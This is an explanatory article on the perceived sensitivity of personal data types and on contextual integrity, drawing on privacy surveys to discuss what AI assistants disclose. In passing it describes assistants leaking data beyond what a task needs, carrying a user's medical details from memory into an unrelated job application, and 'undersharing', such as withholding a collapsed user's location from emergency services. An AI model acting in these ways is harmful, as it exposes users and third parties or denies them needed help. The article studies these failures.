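# How sensitive different types of personal data are, and which disclosures AI assistants should refuse or defer

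## What is sensitive data, and what can an AI assistant disclose?

Sensitive data is personal information that needs extra care because disclosing it could distress or injure the person it describes, such as medical records, bank account numbers and home addresses. Doctors, banks and employers have long had rules about who may receive such information. The question of who may receive it now also arises for AI assistants, which read a person's files and carry out tasks for them, because an assistant can hold all of this information at once and send it anywhere in seconds.

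Such assistants are already on the market. Claude can read an Android phone's location and calendar, compose emails and analyse health data, according to Anthropic's *Using Claude with Android apps*. ChatGPT can connect to Apple Health and to the patient portals of some American health providers (OpenAI, *Health in ChatGPT*). Both companies introduced their Apple Health connections in January 2026, and users choose which data to connect (MacRumors, *Claude AI iPhone App Can Now Connect to Apple Health*, 2026).

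Suppose Nadia has an AI assistant with access to her phone, watch, email and calendar. She wakes with a fever, books a clinic appointment and orders a taxi there. The taxi firm's system requests her current location from the assistant, and the clinic's system requests her body temperature. An hour later, her employer's wellness app requests both.

Location and temperature are both personal data, which means information about a person. Personal data need not be secret, so Nadia's name counts too. A data type is a kind of personal data, such as home address, heart rate or bank account number. It matters how narrowly a data type is defined, because "body temperature" could mean a single thermometer reading or the nightly wrist measurements stored by the watch. Apple explains that the watch works out a baseline after about five nights and then looks for changes from it. Illness, alcohol and the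 menstrual cycle all affect the measurements, and the software can use them to estimate when the wearer ovulated. The clinic wants to know whether Nadia has a fever today, which is a different data type from months of nightly readings.

### What "sensitive" means

The word has three meanings, and they often disagree about the same item.

Perceived sensitivity is how sensitive people say a data type is, or how upset they say its disclosure would make them. People generally rate location as more sensitive than body measurements such as temperature.

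European data protection law lists the types of data that get extra protection, which it calls special category data. The list includes health, religion and political opinions but not location, so the law treats Nadia's health information as more sensitive than her location, roughly the reverse of how people usually rank them.

Privacy harm is a loss that a person suffers because someone collected, disclosed or used information about them. Fraud, stalking, discrimination and humiliation are all privacy harms. Harm can occur even if nobody reads the information. *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* (Register, Khan and colleagues, 2025) describes software that uses personal information to reject a job or mortgage application with no human involved. Harm also depends heavily on circumstances, even for the same type of data. Nadia's location is briefly useful to a taxi driver, but it could be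 dangerous if a violent former partner had it.

A high sensitivity rating suggests that disclosure will upset people, and a place on a legal list brings extra duties for whoever handles the data, but neither determines whether a taxi firm should have someone's location on a particular morning. In *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026) used sensitivity ratings from a consumer survey to describe the data types in their simulated conversations, but they note that the ratings do not show whether sharing is appropriate in a particular context.

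### Contextual integrity

The most influential account of appropriate sharing is contextual integrity, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum first proposed in 2004 and sets out in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy* (2015). Nissenbaum argues that people are disturbed by inappropriate information flow, where a flow passes information about someone from a sender to a recipient under certain conditions. Under this theory, privacy is intact when information flows according to the norms of the setting it belongs to. Settings such as health care, education and family life each have their own roles, purposes and expectations about who tells what to whom. Older theories equated privacy with secrecy, or with a person's control over information about them.

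Five parameters describe a flow. Here they are for Nadia's temperature, in two flows that differ in one parameter only.

| Parameter | What it specifies | Appropriate flow | Inappropriate flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data subject | The person the information describes | Nadia | Nadia |
| Sender | Whoever passes it on | Nadia's assistant | Nadia's assistant |
| Recipient | Whoever receives it | The nurse preparing her appointment | Her line manager |
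| Data type | The kind of information | This morning's temperature | This morning's temperature |
| Transmission principle | The condition under which it passes | In confidence, on request | In confidence, on request |

A nurse at the clinic needs Nadia's temperature to provide the care she came for. Her manager may need to know that she is off sick, but in an ordinary office isn't entitled to know her temperature. These norms can change. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many workplaces took temperatures at the door.

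The transmission principle, the least familiar of the five, is the condition under which information passes from one party to another. In Nissenbaum's example of a mortgage application, a credit bureau sends the applicant's credit report to a bank on condition that the applicant has signed a waiver. Besides consent, possible conditions include confidentiality, legal compulsion, sale and reciprocity, which Nissenbaum, in *Privacy in Context*, finds between friends but not between patient and physician. Changing the condition can make a flow inappropriate, just as changing the recipient can. Nadia's taxi firm may have her location in order to collect her. If the firm were also allowed to sell her location, the flow would be wrong, even though the person, the firm and the data type were the same.

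*Privacy Conductor* (2026) therefore holds that a flow respects contextual integrity only when all five parameters conform to the norms of the setting. *Operationalizing Contextual Integrity in Privacy-Conscious Assistants* (Ghalebikesabi, Bagdasaryan et al., 2024) gives a version that a program could follow, in which a flow is appropriate if at least one norm allows it and no norm forbids it. Under this rule, a flow that no norm addresses is not appropriate.

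This is also why Nissenbaum thinks attempts to reduce privacy to a class of "sensitive" information are "doomed to fail". The parameters are independent, and data type is only one of them. For example, it is inappropriate for a personnel officer to ask about marital status, a fairly mild fact, when interviewing a would-be bank manager, but the same question is normal on a date.

People requesting data can also misstate the parameters. Ebead and colleagues describe a woman with a pending citizenship application who receives a message that officials have flagged her case. When she calls, the man who answers asks for her Social Security number before he will discuss it. The real application form asks for that number, so the request sounds routine, but he does not work for the immigration service. To catch such cases, they ask separately whether the situation calls for the information and whether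 this particular person has a right to it. On an online marketplace, the answer to both questions is no when a fellow shopper chatting about laptops asks for a buyer's home address. A courier firm employee who joins the same chat has a job that sometimes involves addresses, but no delivery to make. After a purchase, the retailer needs the address, but only its delivery team has a right to it, not its marketing team.

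The theory has weaknesses, some of which directly affect assistants. Critics call it conservative because it judges new practices by old ones. Nissenbaum partly accepts this criticism and treats a broken norm as a warning that calls for weighing the interests of those affected, wider values such as fairness, and the purposes of the setting. A harder problem is that the norms are society's, as Ghalebikesabi and colleagues point out, while an assistant works for one person who may be more guarded or more open than most. People also disagree about what counts as a violation, according to research reviewed in *Say Something Else* (2026).

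There may also be no settled norm to find. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) observes that one instruction to an assistant can set off actions across several services at once, which makes the relevant contexts hard to identify in advance. It also records a dispute over whether to revise contextual integrity, supplement it or drop it. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, instead criticize language-model researchers who borrow the theory's vocabulary without its basic tenets. The theory seems more useful for listing what an assistant has to find out before it discloses anything than for deciding whether it should, since Nissenbaum herself expects explicit norms to cover only a fraction of everyday information flows.

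### Who learns what about whom

The requests from the taxi firm and the clinic concern outward disclosure, in which the assistant sends the user's data to an outside party. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues describe an assistant that receives a task, looks up the user's data, may ask the outside party what it wants and in what format, then composes and sends a reply. They define leakage as whatever the assistant shares beyond what the task needs. For an online form, usefulness is the proportion of necessary fields that the assistant fills in correctly, and leakage is the proportion of unnecessary fields that it fills in at all. An assistant that correctly completes every field therefore gets the best possible score for usefulness and the worst for leakage.

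Permission to read data does not include permission to send it. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) gives the example of a postal address, which is appropriate to share in a delivery request but not in a request for product support. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) notes that assistants often have broader permissions than any single task requires, which leaves a wide gap between what they can read and what they should send. The paper adds that information can leak before the assistant produces a final message, for instance in text it passes to another program.

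In *PrivacyFlow*, Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues (2026) sort the failures they found into three groups. An assistant may send the protected fact, or more detail than the task needs. It may use a channel that is too public, such as a calendar description that every guest can read. Or it may leave the fact out but give the recipient enough context to infer it.

Information can also flow the other way, when the assistant tells its user about another person. Suppose Nadia asks why a colleague missed a meeting, and the answer is in an old email thread about his medical leave. She is now the recipient and he is the data subject. Her approval is not enough, because the information is about him, and he is not there to ask. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Trask, Keeling and colleagues (2024) argue that one advantage of contextual integrity is that it covers both users and non-users,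 whereas consent carries out the will of one party at a time. Companies have begun to make this distinction in their products. OpenAI intends its connected health feature for the user's own records and tells people who want to explore someone else's information to use a separate account or project.

Users also confide in the assistant itself. Because this feels like a conversation with one listener, they can easily overlook the company that runs the assistant, which may store what they say. Register and colleagues warn that information is hard to remove from a model once it has entered the training data. They also suspect that people reveal more to humanlike chatbots than they otherwise would, but they call this prediction tentative because some users find such chatbots off-putting and say less.

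*When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) traces how a user's private message to an AI model can reach the state. An automated system flags the message, an employee reads it, the company notifies the police, and prosecutors may use it in court. The paper treats each step as a new flow of information that needs its own justification, because the recipient or the purpose has changed. These steps also pass on information about other people the user wrote about, who are data subjects too.

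Stored conversations can create a privacy problem without leaving the company. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) describes how an assistant's memory can carry medical details that a user shared for health advice into a setting with different norms. Suppose Nadia discusses her fever in March and the assistant brings it up while drafting her job application in June. The assistant obtained the information legitimately, and no outsider gained access to it. Older software mostly avoided this problem because each program served one purpose. Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, point out that a single system now corrects grammar and gives medical and legal guidance, and they argue that no single privacy tool can suit all of those uses.

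### Share, share less, defer or refuse

The assistant can respond to a request in four ways. One is to share what the other party asked for, such as Nadia's location once her taxi is on its way.

An AI assistant can practise data minimisation, which means disclosing only what the task needs, in the least detailed form that will do. For example, it can give a clinic this morning's temperature without the nightly history, and give a restaurant recommendation service a district instead of exact coordinates. Staab and colleagues built a planning system that tries such reductions in a set order. It first leaves out whatever the task does not need, then makes the remainder less precise, then masks particular values, and only then asks the user for consent. Vague wording can still reveal too much. In one of their cases, the phrase "medical hardship" looked harmless until it went to a hospital's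 debt collectors, who could check it against clinical records. Their system leaves an item out if even a vague or masked version would reveal the secret.

An assistant defers when it holds back a disclosure until it has asked the person with the right to decide. That person is usually the user, but for the colleague's medical leave it would be the colleague. Deferring suits the employer's wellness app, since some people would gladly join such a scheme and others would be appalled. The assistant has to word its reply carefully, because if it tells an outsider that it must check whether Nadia wants to mention her fever, it has already disclosed the fever. Staab and colleagues therefore require the assistant to put the choice to the user without repeating the sensitive detail to anyone outside.

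Refusing a disclosure means declining it without giving the user the option to approve it. If Nadia asked the assistant to work out from old messages where a former partner now lives, her approval would not justify the disclosure, because the risk falls on someone else. The system that Staab and colleagues designed likewise blocks high-risk disclosures about other people, however useful. But withholding information can also do harm. Trask and colleagues call this "undersharing" when the assistant could permissibly have disclosed the information. In their example, a user collapses and the assistant, though able to reach the emergency services, withholds the user's location and medical history.

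## Which types of data do people rate as most sensitive?

In almost every survey of perceived sensitivity, passwords, bank details and government identity numbers rank at or near the top, and visible traits such as height, hair colour and gender are near the bottom. Location usually ranks in the upper middle, well above heart rate. Health data is harder to place because it ranges from diagnoses to step counts, which people feel very differently about.

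### An American ranking of 72 data types

Lee, Egelman and colleagues (2015) produced the most detailed ranking, in *Risk Perceptions for Wearable Devices*. In August 2014 they surveyed 1,782 American internet users through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which pays people to do small online tasks. Participants imagined owning the "Cubetastic3000", a computer worn on the head that could record video, sound and body measurements such as heart rate. The researchers invented the device so that strong feelings about a real one, such as Google's smart glasses, wouldn't bias the answers.

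Participants rated how they would feel, from 1 (indifferent) to 5 (very upset), if an app on the device learned a particular fact about them and shared it with a particular recipient "without asking you first". The survey covered 72 data types and four recipients (friends, work contacts, the public and the app's own server), giving 288 combinations. Each participant saw only about six of these, drawn at random.

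Lee and colleagues ranked the data types by the share of people who chose 5, which they call the "very upset rate". They preferred this to an average partly because an average assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is the same size as the step from 4 to 5, and people may not use the scale that way. Also, most people dislike any device that acts without permission, so about 60% of all the answers were 5s, and the data types differ in how many people chose 5. The rates only support comparisons, though. They show that people mind losing control of their bank details more than of their heart rate data, but not how upset anyone would be if either disclosure really happened.

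The table gives the very upset rate for some of the 72 types.

| Data type | All recipients | Friends | The public | Work contacts | The app's server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank account information | 96% | 94% | 95% | 100% | 90% |
| Social security number | 95% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 88% |
| Medical conditions | 78% | 92% | 85% | 85% | 40% |
| Home address | 65% | 61% | 87% | 69% | 40% |
| Location to within metres | 61% | 57% | 92% | 63% | 25% |
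| When you are sick or healthy | 48% | 40% | 61% | 62% | 26% |
| Name | 43% | 50% | 68% | 26% | 32% |
| Heart rate | 27.5% | 21% | 36% | 44% | 9% |
| Gender | 15% | 15% | 19% | 15% | 9% |

Participants rated a video of themselves unclothed as the most sensitive type of data, narrowly ahead of bank details. The ten most sensitive types also included other embarrassing images, website passwords and credit card details.

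Small gaps in the first column mean little, because each figure is based on roughly 150 answers and could easily be off by eight points in either direction. For example, "address" scored 73% and "home address" scored 65%, though most people would take them to mean the same thing. So the four-point gap between home address and location is no evidence that people care more about one than the other. The 34-point gap between location and heart rate is far too large to be chance.

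Participants rated medical conditions as more sensitive than location, but location as more sensitive than a single body measurement. This qualifies the common claim that people care more about location than about health.

The researchers also sorted the 72 types into broad groups. Disclosures with a financial risk had an average "very upset" rate of 82%, compared with 47% for those that revealed medical information. But the medical group included age, gender and emotional state, which lowered its average. The "demographic" group had a high rate of 65% because it included social security numbers and bank details. An assistant that applied one sensitivity level to everything labelled "medical" would treat a person's age as being as sensitive as a diagnosis.

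### Friends, colleagues, the public and the app

Averaged over all data types, 75% of answers were "very upset" when the recipient was work contacts, 72% when it was the public, 69% when it was friends, and 42% when it was the app's server. People evidently object much more to other people learning about them than to a company's computer storing the information. The question's wording probably contributed to this difference, since it said the app's server would not share the data with anyone else, an assurance real companies don't always offer.

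A data type's overall rate can hide large differences between recipients. The rate for location was 92% when the public received it and 25% when only the app's server did. The order of some types also changed with the recipient. Names bothered people less than heart rate when the recipient was work contacts, who presumably know the name already, but far more when it was the public. News that someone is sick or healthy scored well below location for friends and the public, but about the same for work contacts, at 62% and 63%. If Nadia's employer asks for both her temperature and her location, her assistant therefore has no reason, based on these figures, to treat her temperature as safer to share.

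However, each figure for one data type and one recipient is based on only about 36 answers, so a figure in the middle of the range could be off by 15 points or more. The broad difference between the app's server and human recipients is reliable, but the difference between friends and colleagues for any single data type is at best suggestive.

In Lee and colleagues' statistical models, data type was a better predictor than recipient of whether someone would be very upset. That result depends on which data types and recipients people were asked about. The data types varied very widely, from gender to naked video, but the recipients did not include an insurer, an advertiser or a violent former partner. The recipient might have mattered much more if the study had included a wider range of them.

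### Germany, Britain, Brazil and the United States

In *Putting Privacy into Perspective*, Schomakers, Lidynia and colleagues (2019) asked 601 German internet users, aged 15 to 69, to rate 40 data types from 1 (not sensitive at all) to 6 (very sensitive). They named no recipient or purpose, reasoning that information online lasts and spreads, so people have to judge its sensitivity without knowing who will eventually see it.

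Passwords were rated most sensitive, with an average of 5.57, just ahead of financial account numbers at 5.55. Passport numbers scored 4.99 and fingerprints 4.94. GPS location (4.63), home address (4.61) and medical history (4.60) were nearly tied. Browsing history scored 4.33, medication 4.04 and sexual preferences 3.84. Political affiliation (3.38) and weight (3.26) fell in the band the researchers label "rather not sensitive". Height scored 2.51, and a pet's name came last at 2.09.

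The German respondents largely agreed on how sensitive passwords are. Their ratings for sexual preferences were spread almost twice as widely, so the middling average combines people who consider this information barely sensitive with people who consider it very sensitive.

Most of the German list came from an earlier survey by Markos, Milne and Peltier, *Information Sensitivity and Willingness to Provide Continua* (2017), which compared consumers in the United States and Brazil. Americans generally rated information as more sensitive than Brazilians did and were less willing to share it. Passwords, financial account numbers, credit card numbers and official identifiers formed a highly sensitive group in both countries. Americans rated social security numbers as most sensitive, and height, race and number of children as least sensitive. The German ratings fell, on average, between the American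 and Brazilian ones.

*An Investigation Into the Sensitivity of Personal Information and Implications for Disclosure* (2022) surveyed 491 people in Britain, chosen to match the population by age, sex and ethnicity. They rated a partly different list of 40 items on the same six-point scale as the German participants. Passwords again came first, with 92% of participants giving them the highest rating, followed by bank account credentials (87%) and credit card numbers (83%). Hair colour, gender and height came last. Religion and ethnic origin also ranked near the bottom, at about the level of marital status and occupation.

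People in the four countries therefore agree about which types of data are most and least sensitive, and disagree mostly about those in between. Britons rated current location, home address, private phone number and income as highly sensitive, while people in the other three countries gave these medium or low ratings. Americans and Brazilians considered licence plates highly sensitive, Britons considered them moderately sensitive, and Germans considered them hardly sensitive at all. Germans gave credit scores a medium rating, while people in the other three countries gave them a high one.

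Local circumstances may explain some of this. Germany has no all-purpose social security number, so Germans have less reason to fear losing theirs than Americans, whose numbers can be used to open accounts. Schomakers and colleagues suggest that Germans are relaxed about licence plates either because they trust the law to prevent misuse or because they don't realise what someone could do with the data.

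The national comparison is weaker than it looks, though. Each team grouped its items statistically and then compared the groups, but the British researchers used a different grouping method from the others, with four groups instead of three. An item can therefore be "medium" in one study and "high" in another just because the boundary between groups is different. German participants rated GPS location 4.63 out of 6, so they considered it at least somewhat sensitive, even though it fell into a lower group than in Britain.

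### The kinds of harm people have in mind

Milne and colleagues tried to explain the rankings in *Information Sensitivity Typology* (2017). They asked American consumers about 52 data types, and for each type measured four kinds of perceived risk: physical, psychological, monetary and social. They also measured overall sensitivity and willingness to provide the information. They then grouped together the data types with similar risks, which produced six clusters:

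- basic demographics, such as gender and birth date
- personal preferences, which include religion and political affiliation
- contact information
- community interaction
- financial information
- secure identifiers, such as the social security number

Secure identifiers and financial information were the more sensitive clusters, while demographics and preferences were among the less sensitive. Grouping data types into clusters explains more than a single ranking can, because two types can be equally sensitive for different reasons. A leaked card number threatens someone's money, but a bank can replace the card the same day. A leaked home address may threaten someone's safety, and it can't be replaced as quickly.

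Milne and colleagues also divided their participants into segments and found that the order of the clusters stayed the same even when one segment saw far more risk than another. Lee and colleagues' results are compatible with this. General concern about privacy was a better predictor than age of how often a participant would be very upset, and education made no detectable difference. Cautious and relaxed people seem to differ more in how much they worry than in which data they worry about most. If so, an assistant could start from a common ranking but would still have to learn how sensitive data must be before a particular user objects to its disclosure. However, the ranking covers only six broad clusters, and people may well order the individual items within them differently.

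The British survey asked people to say in their own words what makes information sensitive. Participants mentioned finance most often, considerably more than health, and many worried about fraud or identity theft. Others feared that someone could trace them to their home or workplace. Some mentioned embarrassment, discrimination or damage to a career, usually giving medical records, religion or politics as the example. A few pointed out that a home address is harder to change than an email address.

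Two of the answers are hard to place in a ranking of data types. Some participants worried about consequences for their family and friends, which surveys about a person's own data rarely measure. Others named apparently trivial facts, such as a pet's name or a mother's maiden name, because websites use them as answers to security questions. The pet's name was the least sensitive item on the German list. Both views could be right, since the name is harmless until someone uses it to get into a bank account.

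Ratings also differed by sex, age and education. Women rated income, weight and criminal records as more sensitive than men did. People aged 18 to 24 were less concerned about credit scores, and the researchers suggest this is because few of them need large loans yet. People who left school before taking a post-16 qualification rated their current location as less sensitive than others did.

### Is location more sensitive than body temperature?

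A search found no survey that asked people to rate both body temperature and location, although one may exist. The comparison therefore uses heart rate, the most similar body measurement that researchers have tested against location.

*Users' Concern for Privacy in Context-Aware Reasoning Systems* (Forstmann, Giaretta and Renoux, 2020) reports a survey of 287 people about 13 sensors, including one for heart rate and one for temperature. The temperature sensor measured the room to control a thermostat, so the study doesn't show how sensitive people consider body temperature. Participants were about equally concerned about having sensors in their homes and on their bodies, with averages of 3.39 and 3.36 out of 7. However, they worried more about other people seeing data from the home sensors than from the body sensors. This is consistent with the idea that people guard information about where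 they are and what they are doing more closely than readings from their bodies.

In *Wearable Sensing Devices*, Nnaji, Awolusi and colleagues (2021) surveyed 330 American construction workers and managers who had used wearable safety equipment. They asked whether workers would share each kind of reading, including body temperature, with safety staff. About two in three workers were willing to share the data in general. The results can't be used to compare body temperature with location, because the researchers asked about a worker's distance from hazards such as live cables, not about where the worker was. Safety staff also have an obvious reason to want to know that someone is overheating.

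The evidence on heart rate is better. In *Fitness Tracking Technologies*, Fietkiewicz and Ilhan (2020) asked 590 people in the European Union and the United States to rate 23 kinds of data that fitness trackers and their apps collect, from 1 ("I would make it public") to 5 ("I don't want anyone to know it"). Heart rate had a median of 3 among current and former users and 4 among people who had never used a tracker. GPS data had a median of 5 in all three groups.

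| Survey | Measure | Location | Body measurements | Other health information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Share "very upset" | 61% (to within metres) | Heart rate 27.5% | Medical conditions 78% |
| Schomakers and colleagues | Average, 1 to 6 | GPS 4.63 | Weight 3.26, height 2.51 | Medical history 4.60 |
| Fietkiewicz and Ilhan | Median, 1 to 5 | GPS 5 | Heart rate 3 or 4, weight 4 | Menstrual cycle 4 or 5 |

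Respondents in all three surveys rated location as more sensitive than simple body measurements, even though the surveys differed in country, questions and scale. No survey found location clearly more sensitive than the more revealing kinds of health information.

The top of the Fietkiewicz and Ilhan scale can't be taken literally, because at least half of the participants said they didn't want anyone to know their GPS data, yet more than half of the sample was using a fitness tracking app at the time. The sample also came from social media and survey-sharing sites, so it may not be typical. Non-users may have rated heart rate higher because wearing a tracker makes people more relaxed about the data, or because people who are already relaxed about it are more likely to buy a tracker.

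We can only guess how people would rate the sensitivity of temperature data. One normal reading is probably about as sensitive as heart rate. A reading of 39°C shows that the person is ill, which brings it closer to "when you are sick or healthy", the item that upset 48% of participants in the survey by Lee and colleagues. Months of nightly readings can reveal ovulation and may rank higher still, since Fietkiewicz and Ilhan found that current users and non-users rated menstrual data as highly as GPS data.

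More recent evidence also suggests that people consider location data sensitive. Roque and Felt (2025), in *Acceptability of Active and Passive Data Collection Methods for Mobile Health Research*, asked 1,489 American adults what they would contribute to a research study. Sensors that track location around the home were among the least acceptable, while heart rate monitors were among the sensors people were most willing to wear.

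They also asked for how many days, up to a maximum of 100, people would carry a GPS sensor or an air pollution sensor. For both, the instructions were to clip the device to a bag or clothing every day and keep it charged. People offered an average of 58 days for air pollution and 37 for GPS. Since the effort was the same, the three-week difference presumably comes from what the devices record. Privacy may not explain the whole difference, because people may have found it easier to see why a health study would measure air pollution.

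*The Role of Data Type and Recipient in Individuals' Perspectives* reports a survey about sharing smartphone data for mental health care. Participants were most comfortable giving doctors information about sleep, mood and physical activity, and least comfortable giving them location and communication logs. Doctors have an obvious use for the first three. Results like these measure willingness to share for a particular purpose, which is related to perceived sensitivity but isn't the same thing.

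*Exploring User Perspectives on Data Collection, Data Sharing Preferences, and Privacy Concerns* (2025), a survey about remote health care technology, doesn't help with the comparison because it groups heart rate, blood pressure and other basic bodily functions into one "vital signs" category and has no category for location.

### How the question changes the answer

Lee and colleagues asked about an app that shares data without permission, a scenario that encourages people to be upset. By contrast, the American think tank ITIF (2019) asked whether people would let a mobile app collect their location or biometrics (body data such as fingerprints) in return for a stated benefit, such as free navigation or easier sign-in. Only 33% refused in every scenario.

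The two results are compatible, because a person can be very upset when an app takes their location without asking and still be happy to share it to get directions. But the first survey on its own would suggest that most people want to keep their location to themselves, and the second that most will share it. For an assistant, the first survey is the better guide to how users will react if it shares something without asking, and the second to what they might agree to if it asks.

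Ratings also depend on how precisely a question describes the data. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, the very upset rate for health-related items was 78% for medical conditions, 69% for medication, 48% for being sick or healthy, 41% for sleeping patterns and 27.5% for heart rate. A survey that asked only about "health data" would have produced one number somewhere in that range, depending on what each participant pictured.

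For location, the effect of reducing precision depends on how much detail is lost. Tracking to within centimetres and tracking to within metres scored almost the same in the American survey (64% and 61%), which makes sense because either is enough to find someone. On a six-point scale, the German participants gave GPS location 4.63 but a postcode only 3.13, slightly below weight. Rounding coordinates to the nearest few metres would therefore do little to reassure a user, but giving a district instead of an exact position probably would help.

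## Do the ratings change with the recipient and the purpose?

Yes, and they often vary more with the recipient and the purpose than with the type of data. The main exception is a study of chatbot conversations, in which neither the recipient nor the purpose had a detectable effect.

Most surveys of perceived sensitivity ask people to rate a data type on its own, so participants have to imagine who will get it and why. Lee and colleagues told participants who would receive the data, but not why.

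### How a factorial vignette study works

A factorial vignette study specifies these details and varies them across short scenarios, called vignettes, which participants rate. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2025) gives the example of whether it is acceptable for a professor to tell the department chair about a student's poor attendance without the student's consent. A researcher could replace the chair with the student's parents or a future employer, replace attendance with exam marks or a medical condition, and add the student's consent. Combining three recipients, three data types, and the presence or absence of consent gives 18 vignettes.

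A computer picks each detail at random, so the vignettes about parents contain roughly the same mix of data types and conditions as those about the chair. If people rate the vignettes about parents lower, the recipient must be the reason. A statistical model estimates the effect of every detail at once and allows for people who rate everything low.

*Putting mobile application privacy in context* (Martin and Shilton, 2016) gives two reasons for preferring this method to direct questions. People tend to exaggerate their concern when asked directly about privacy, and they struggle to say which details matter most to them. In the study, 1,915 people made 77,480 ratings of vignettes about mobile apps. Their general attitudes to privacy poorly predicted how they judged specific scenarios.

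The method's average effects can hide interactions, where the effect of one detail depends on another. If a detail raises the ratings in half the vignettes and lowers them equally in the other half, its average effect is zero, even though it matters in every vignette.

### Health information and shopping habits

Martin and Nissenbaum (2016), in *Measuring Privacy*, used vignettes to test whether "sensitive" is a stable label. They first had 569 people rate data types using questions from Pew Research Center's *Public Perceptions of Privacy and Security in the Post-Snowden Era*. Pew had found that Americans considered social security numbers the most sensitive type and purchasing habits and media tastes among the least. Martin and Nissenbaum's participants agreed with Pew's about which types were highly sensitive.

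The participants also rated vignettes in which an organisation or professional collected a type of information about them for a stated use. The recipients included a doctor, a health insurer, a clothing store, a search website, an employer, a school and a library. Each recipient had one use that fitted its normal role and one commercial use. For example, the doctor either used the information to diagnose and treat the participant or sold it to pharmaceutical companies for marketing.

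Participants rated how strongly they agreed that each vignette met their privacy expectations, from −100 (strongly disagree) to +100 (strongly agree). The table gives some of the average ratings from *At the Intersection of Ethics and Technology*, a lecture that presented the study (Nissenbaum, 2016).

| Recipient and use | Health information | Purchasing habits |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor, to diagnose and treat | +71 | −14 |
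| Health insurer, to detect fraud | +33 | −23 |
| Search website, to order results | −36 | +6 |
| Clothing store, to make recommendations | −66 | +20 |
| Doctor, selling to drug companies | −55 | −66 |
| Clothing store, selling to a tracking company | −73 | −39 |

In a ranking that doesn't specify recipient or use, health information is far more sensitive than shopping habits. But people were much happier for their doctor to have their health information than their shopping habits, and the order reversed for a clothing store. No single sensitivity score for health could predict both results. This is why Martin and Nissenbaum call recipient and use "confounding variables". When a survey leaves them out, its ratings partly reflect the recipients and uses that people imagine.

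Whether a recipient is acceptable also depends on how they use the data. The rating for a doctor having health information fell by about 126 points when the doctor sold it. Information about participants' friends got a negative average rating in every combination shown in the lecture, presumably because none of these recipients normally needs it.

The drop for commercial uses is hard to attribute to purpose alone. When a doctor sells health records to a drug company, both the purpose and the recipient change. The researchers also chose these uses as examples of inappropriate flows, so their low ratings are unsurprising. The differences between recipients in the first four rows don't have this problem, because each recipient is doing something ordinary.

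Martin and Nissenbaum also tested privacy researcher Alan Westin's popular division of the public into privacy "fundamentalists", "pragmatists" and the "unconcerned". These categories mattered little compared with the details of the vignette. Even the unconcerned rated the vignettes, on average, as not meeting their expectations, and all three groups largely agreed about what violates privacy. An assistant therefore shouldn't take a user's relaxed attitude to privacy as permission to share their information with anyone.

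### Online services and connected devices

A survey of 1,200 people, representative of internet users in the United Kingdom, supports the same conclusion. *Sensitivity of Personal Data Items in Different Online Contexts* reports how they felt about giving items such as their full name or mobile number to online shops, social networks and search engines. They seldom rated an item as sensitive if the service could not work without it. They were generally more sensitive about data that a service collected in the background than about data they typed in themselves.

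People also care whether they have dealt with the recipient before. *If You Put All The Pieces Together*, a survey of 918 people, found that their comfort with companies combining data from several services depended heavily on the type of data, the type of service and whether they had a direct relationship with the company.

The case for data type is stronger in a study of connected devices, such as smart watches and security cameras. For *Privacy Expectations and Preferences in an IoT World* (2017), Emami-Naeini, Bhagavatula and colleagues showed 1,007 Americans 14 scenarios each. In one, a smart watch tracks the wearer's position at work and shares it with the manufacturer, which uses it to plan emergency escape routes and keeps it until the wearer leaves for the day. The researchers varied eight details and chose 380 of the 126,720 possible combinations that could plausibly happen.

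About 77% of responses were "uncomfortable" or "very uncomfortable" when a device collected biometric data such as fingerprints, compared with 65% for a person's specific position and 30% for whether someone was present. Room temperature also caused little discomfort.

Of the individual details, data type best explained how comfortable participants were, followed by whether they thought the use would benefit them. Where the device collected the data, whether anyone shared it and how long the company kept it explained much less. Sharing bothered participants more when they saw no benefit in it.

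However, we can't tell from this study whether data type matters more than purpose. The researchers left purpose out of their model because it was tied to other details, such as the place and who benefited. They used participants' opinions about the benefit instead, but someone who already disliked a scenario may have called it useless for that reason. Of the 842 written comments that mentioned a particular detail, 63% mentioned purpose and only 26% mentioned data type.

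Emami-Naeini and colleagues also tried to predict each person's comfort from three of that person's answers and everyone else's answers. With neutral answers excluded, the predictions were right 78% of the time. But when the program predicted that someone would be comfortable, it was right only about 55% of the time. An assistant that learned a user's preferences this way would often be wrong when it predicted that the user would be comfortable with sharing.

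### Location data is not all alike

The studies described so far treat location as one data type. Awasthi, Abrar and colleagues (2025), in *From "I have nothing to hide" to "It looks like stalking"*, divided it into 18 kinds, from a person's home address to the routes they walk. They showed 1,405 Americans five vignettes each, such as one in which a doctor wants detailed records of the participant's walks in order to monitor their wellness.

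The table compares the odds of a more comfortable rating with those for a reference case. The reference recipient is a commercial company, the reference purpose is advertising, and the reference data is a detailed record of places visited. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds are twice as high as in the reference case.

| Detail varied | Lowest odds ratio | Highest odds ratio | Highest divided by lowest |
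|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Employer, 0.54 | Family, 4.09 | 7.6 |
| Purpose | Monitoring the person's movements, 0.52 | Designing walking and cycling routes, 1.79 | 3.4 |
| Kind of location data | Most frequent trips in detail, 0.74 | Walking activity without the routes, 1.58 | 2.1 |

When only location data is considered, the recipient affects the ratings most. Doctors and emergency services had about three times the odds of a favorable rating that a commercial company had. Purpose had a less consistent effect, and only two of the nine alternatives differed detectably from advertising. The researchers had removed implausible combinations, so some recipients appeared with more sympathetic purposes than others, though they used a model to try to separate the two effects.

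People's willingness to share their location also depends on the place. Awasthi and colleagues cite earlier research in which people were much more comfortable sharing the location of their home or workplace than their presence at a rally or medical facility. An outsider can learn little about someone's health or politics from a home address.

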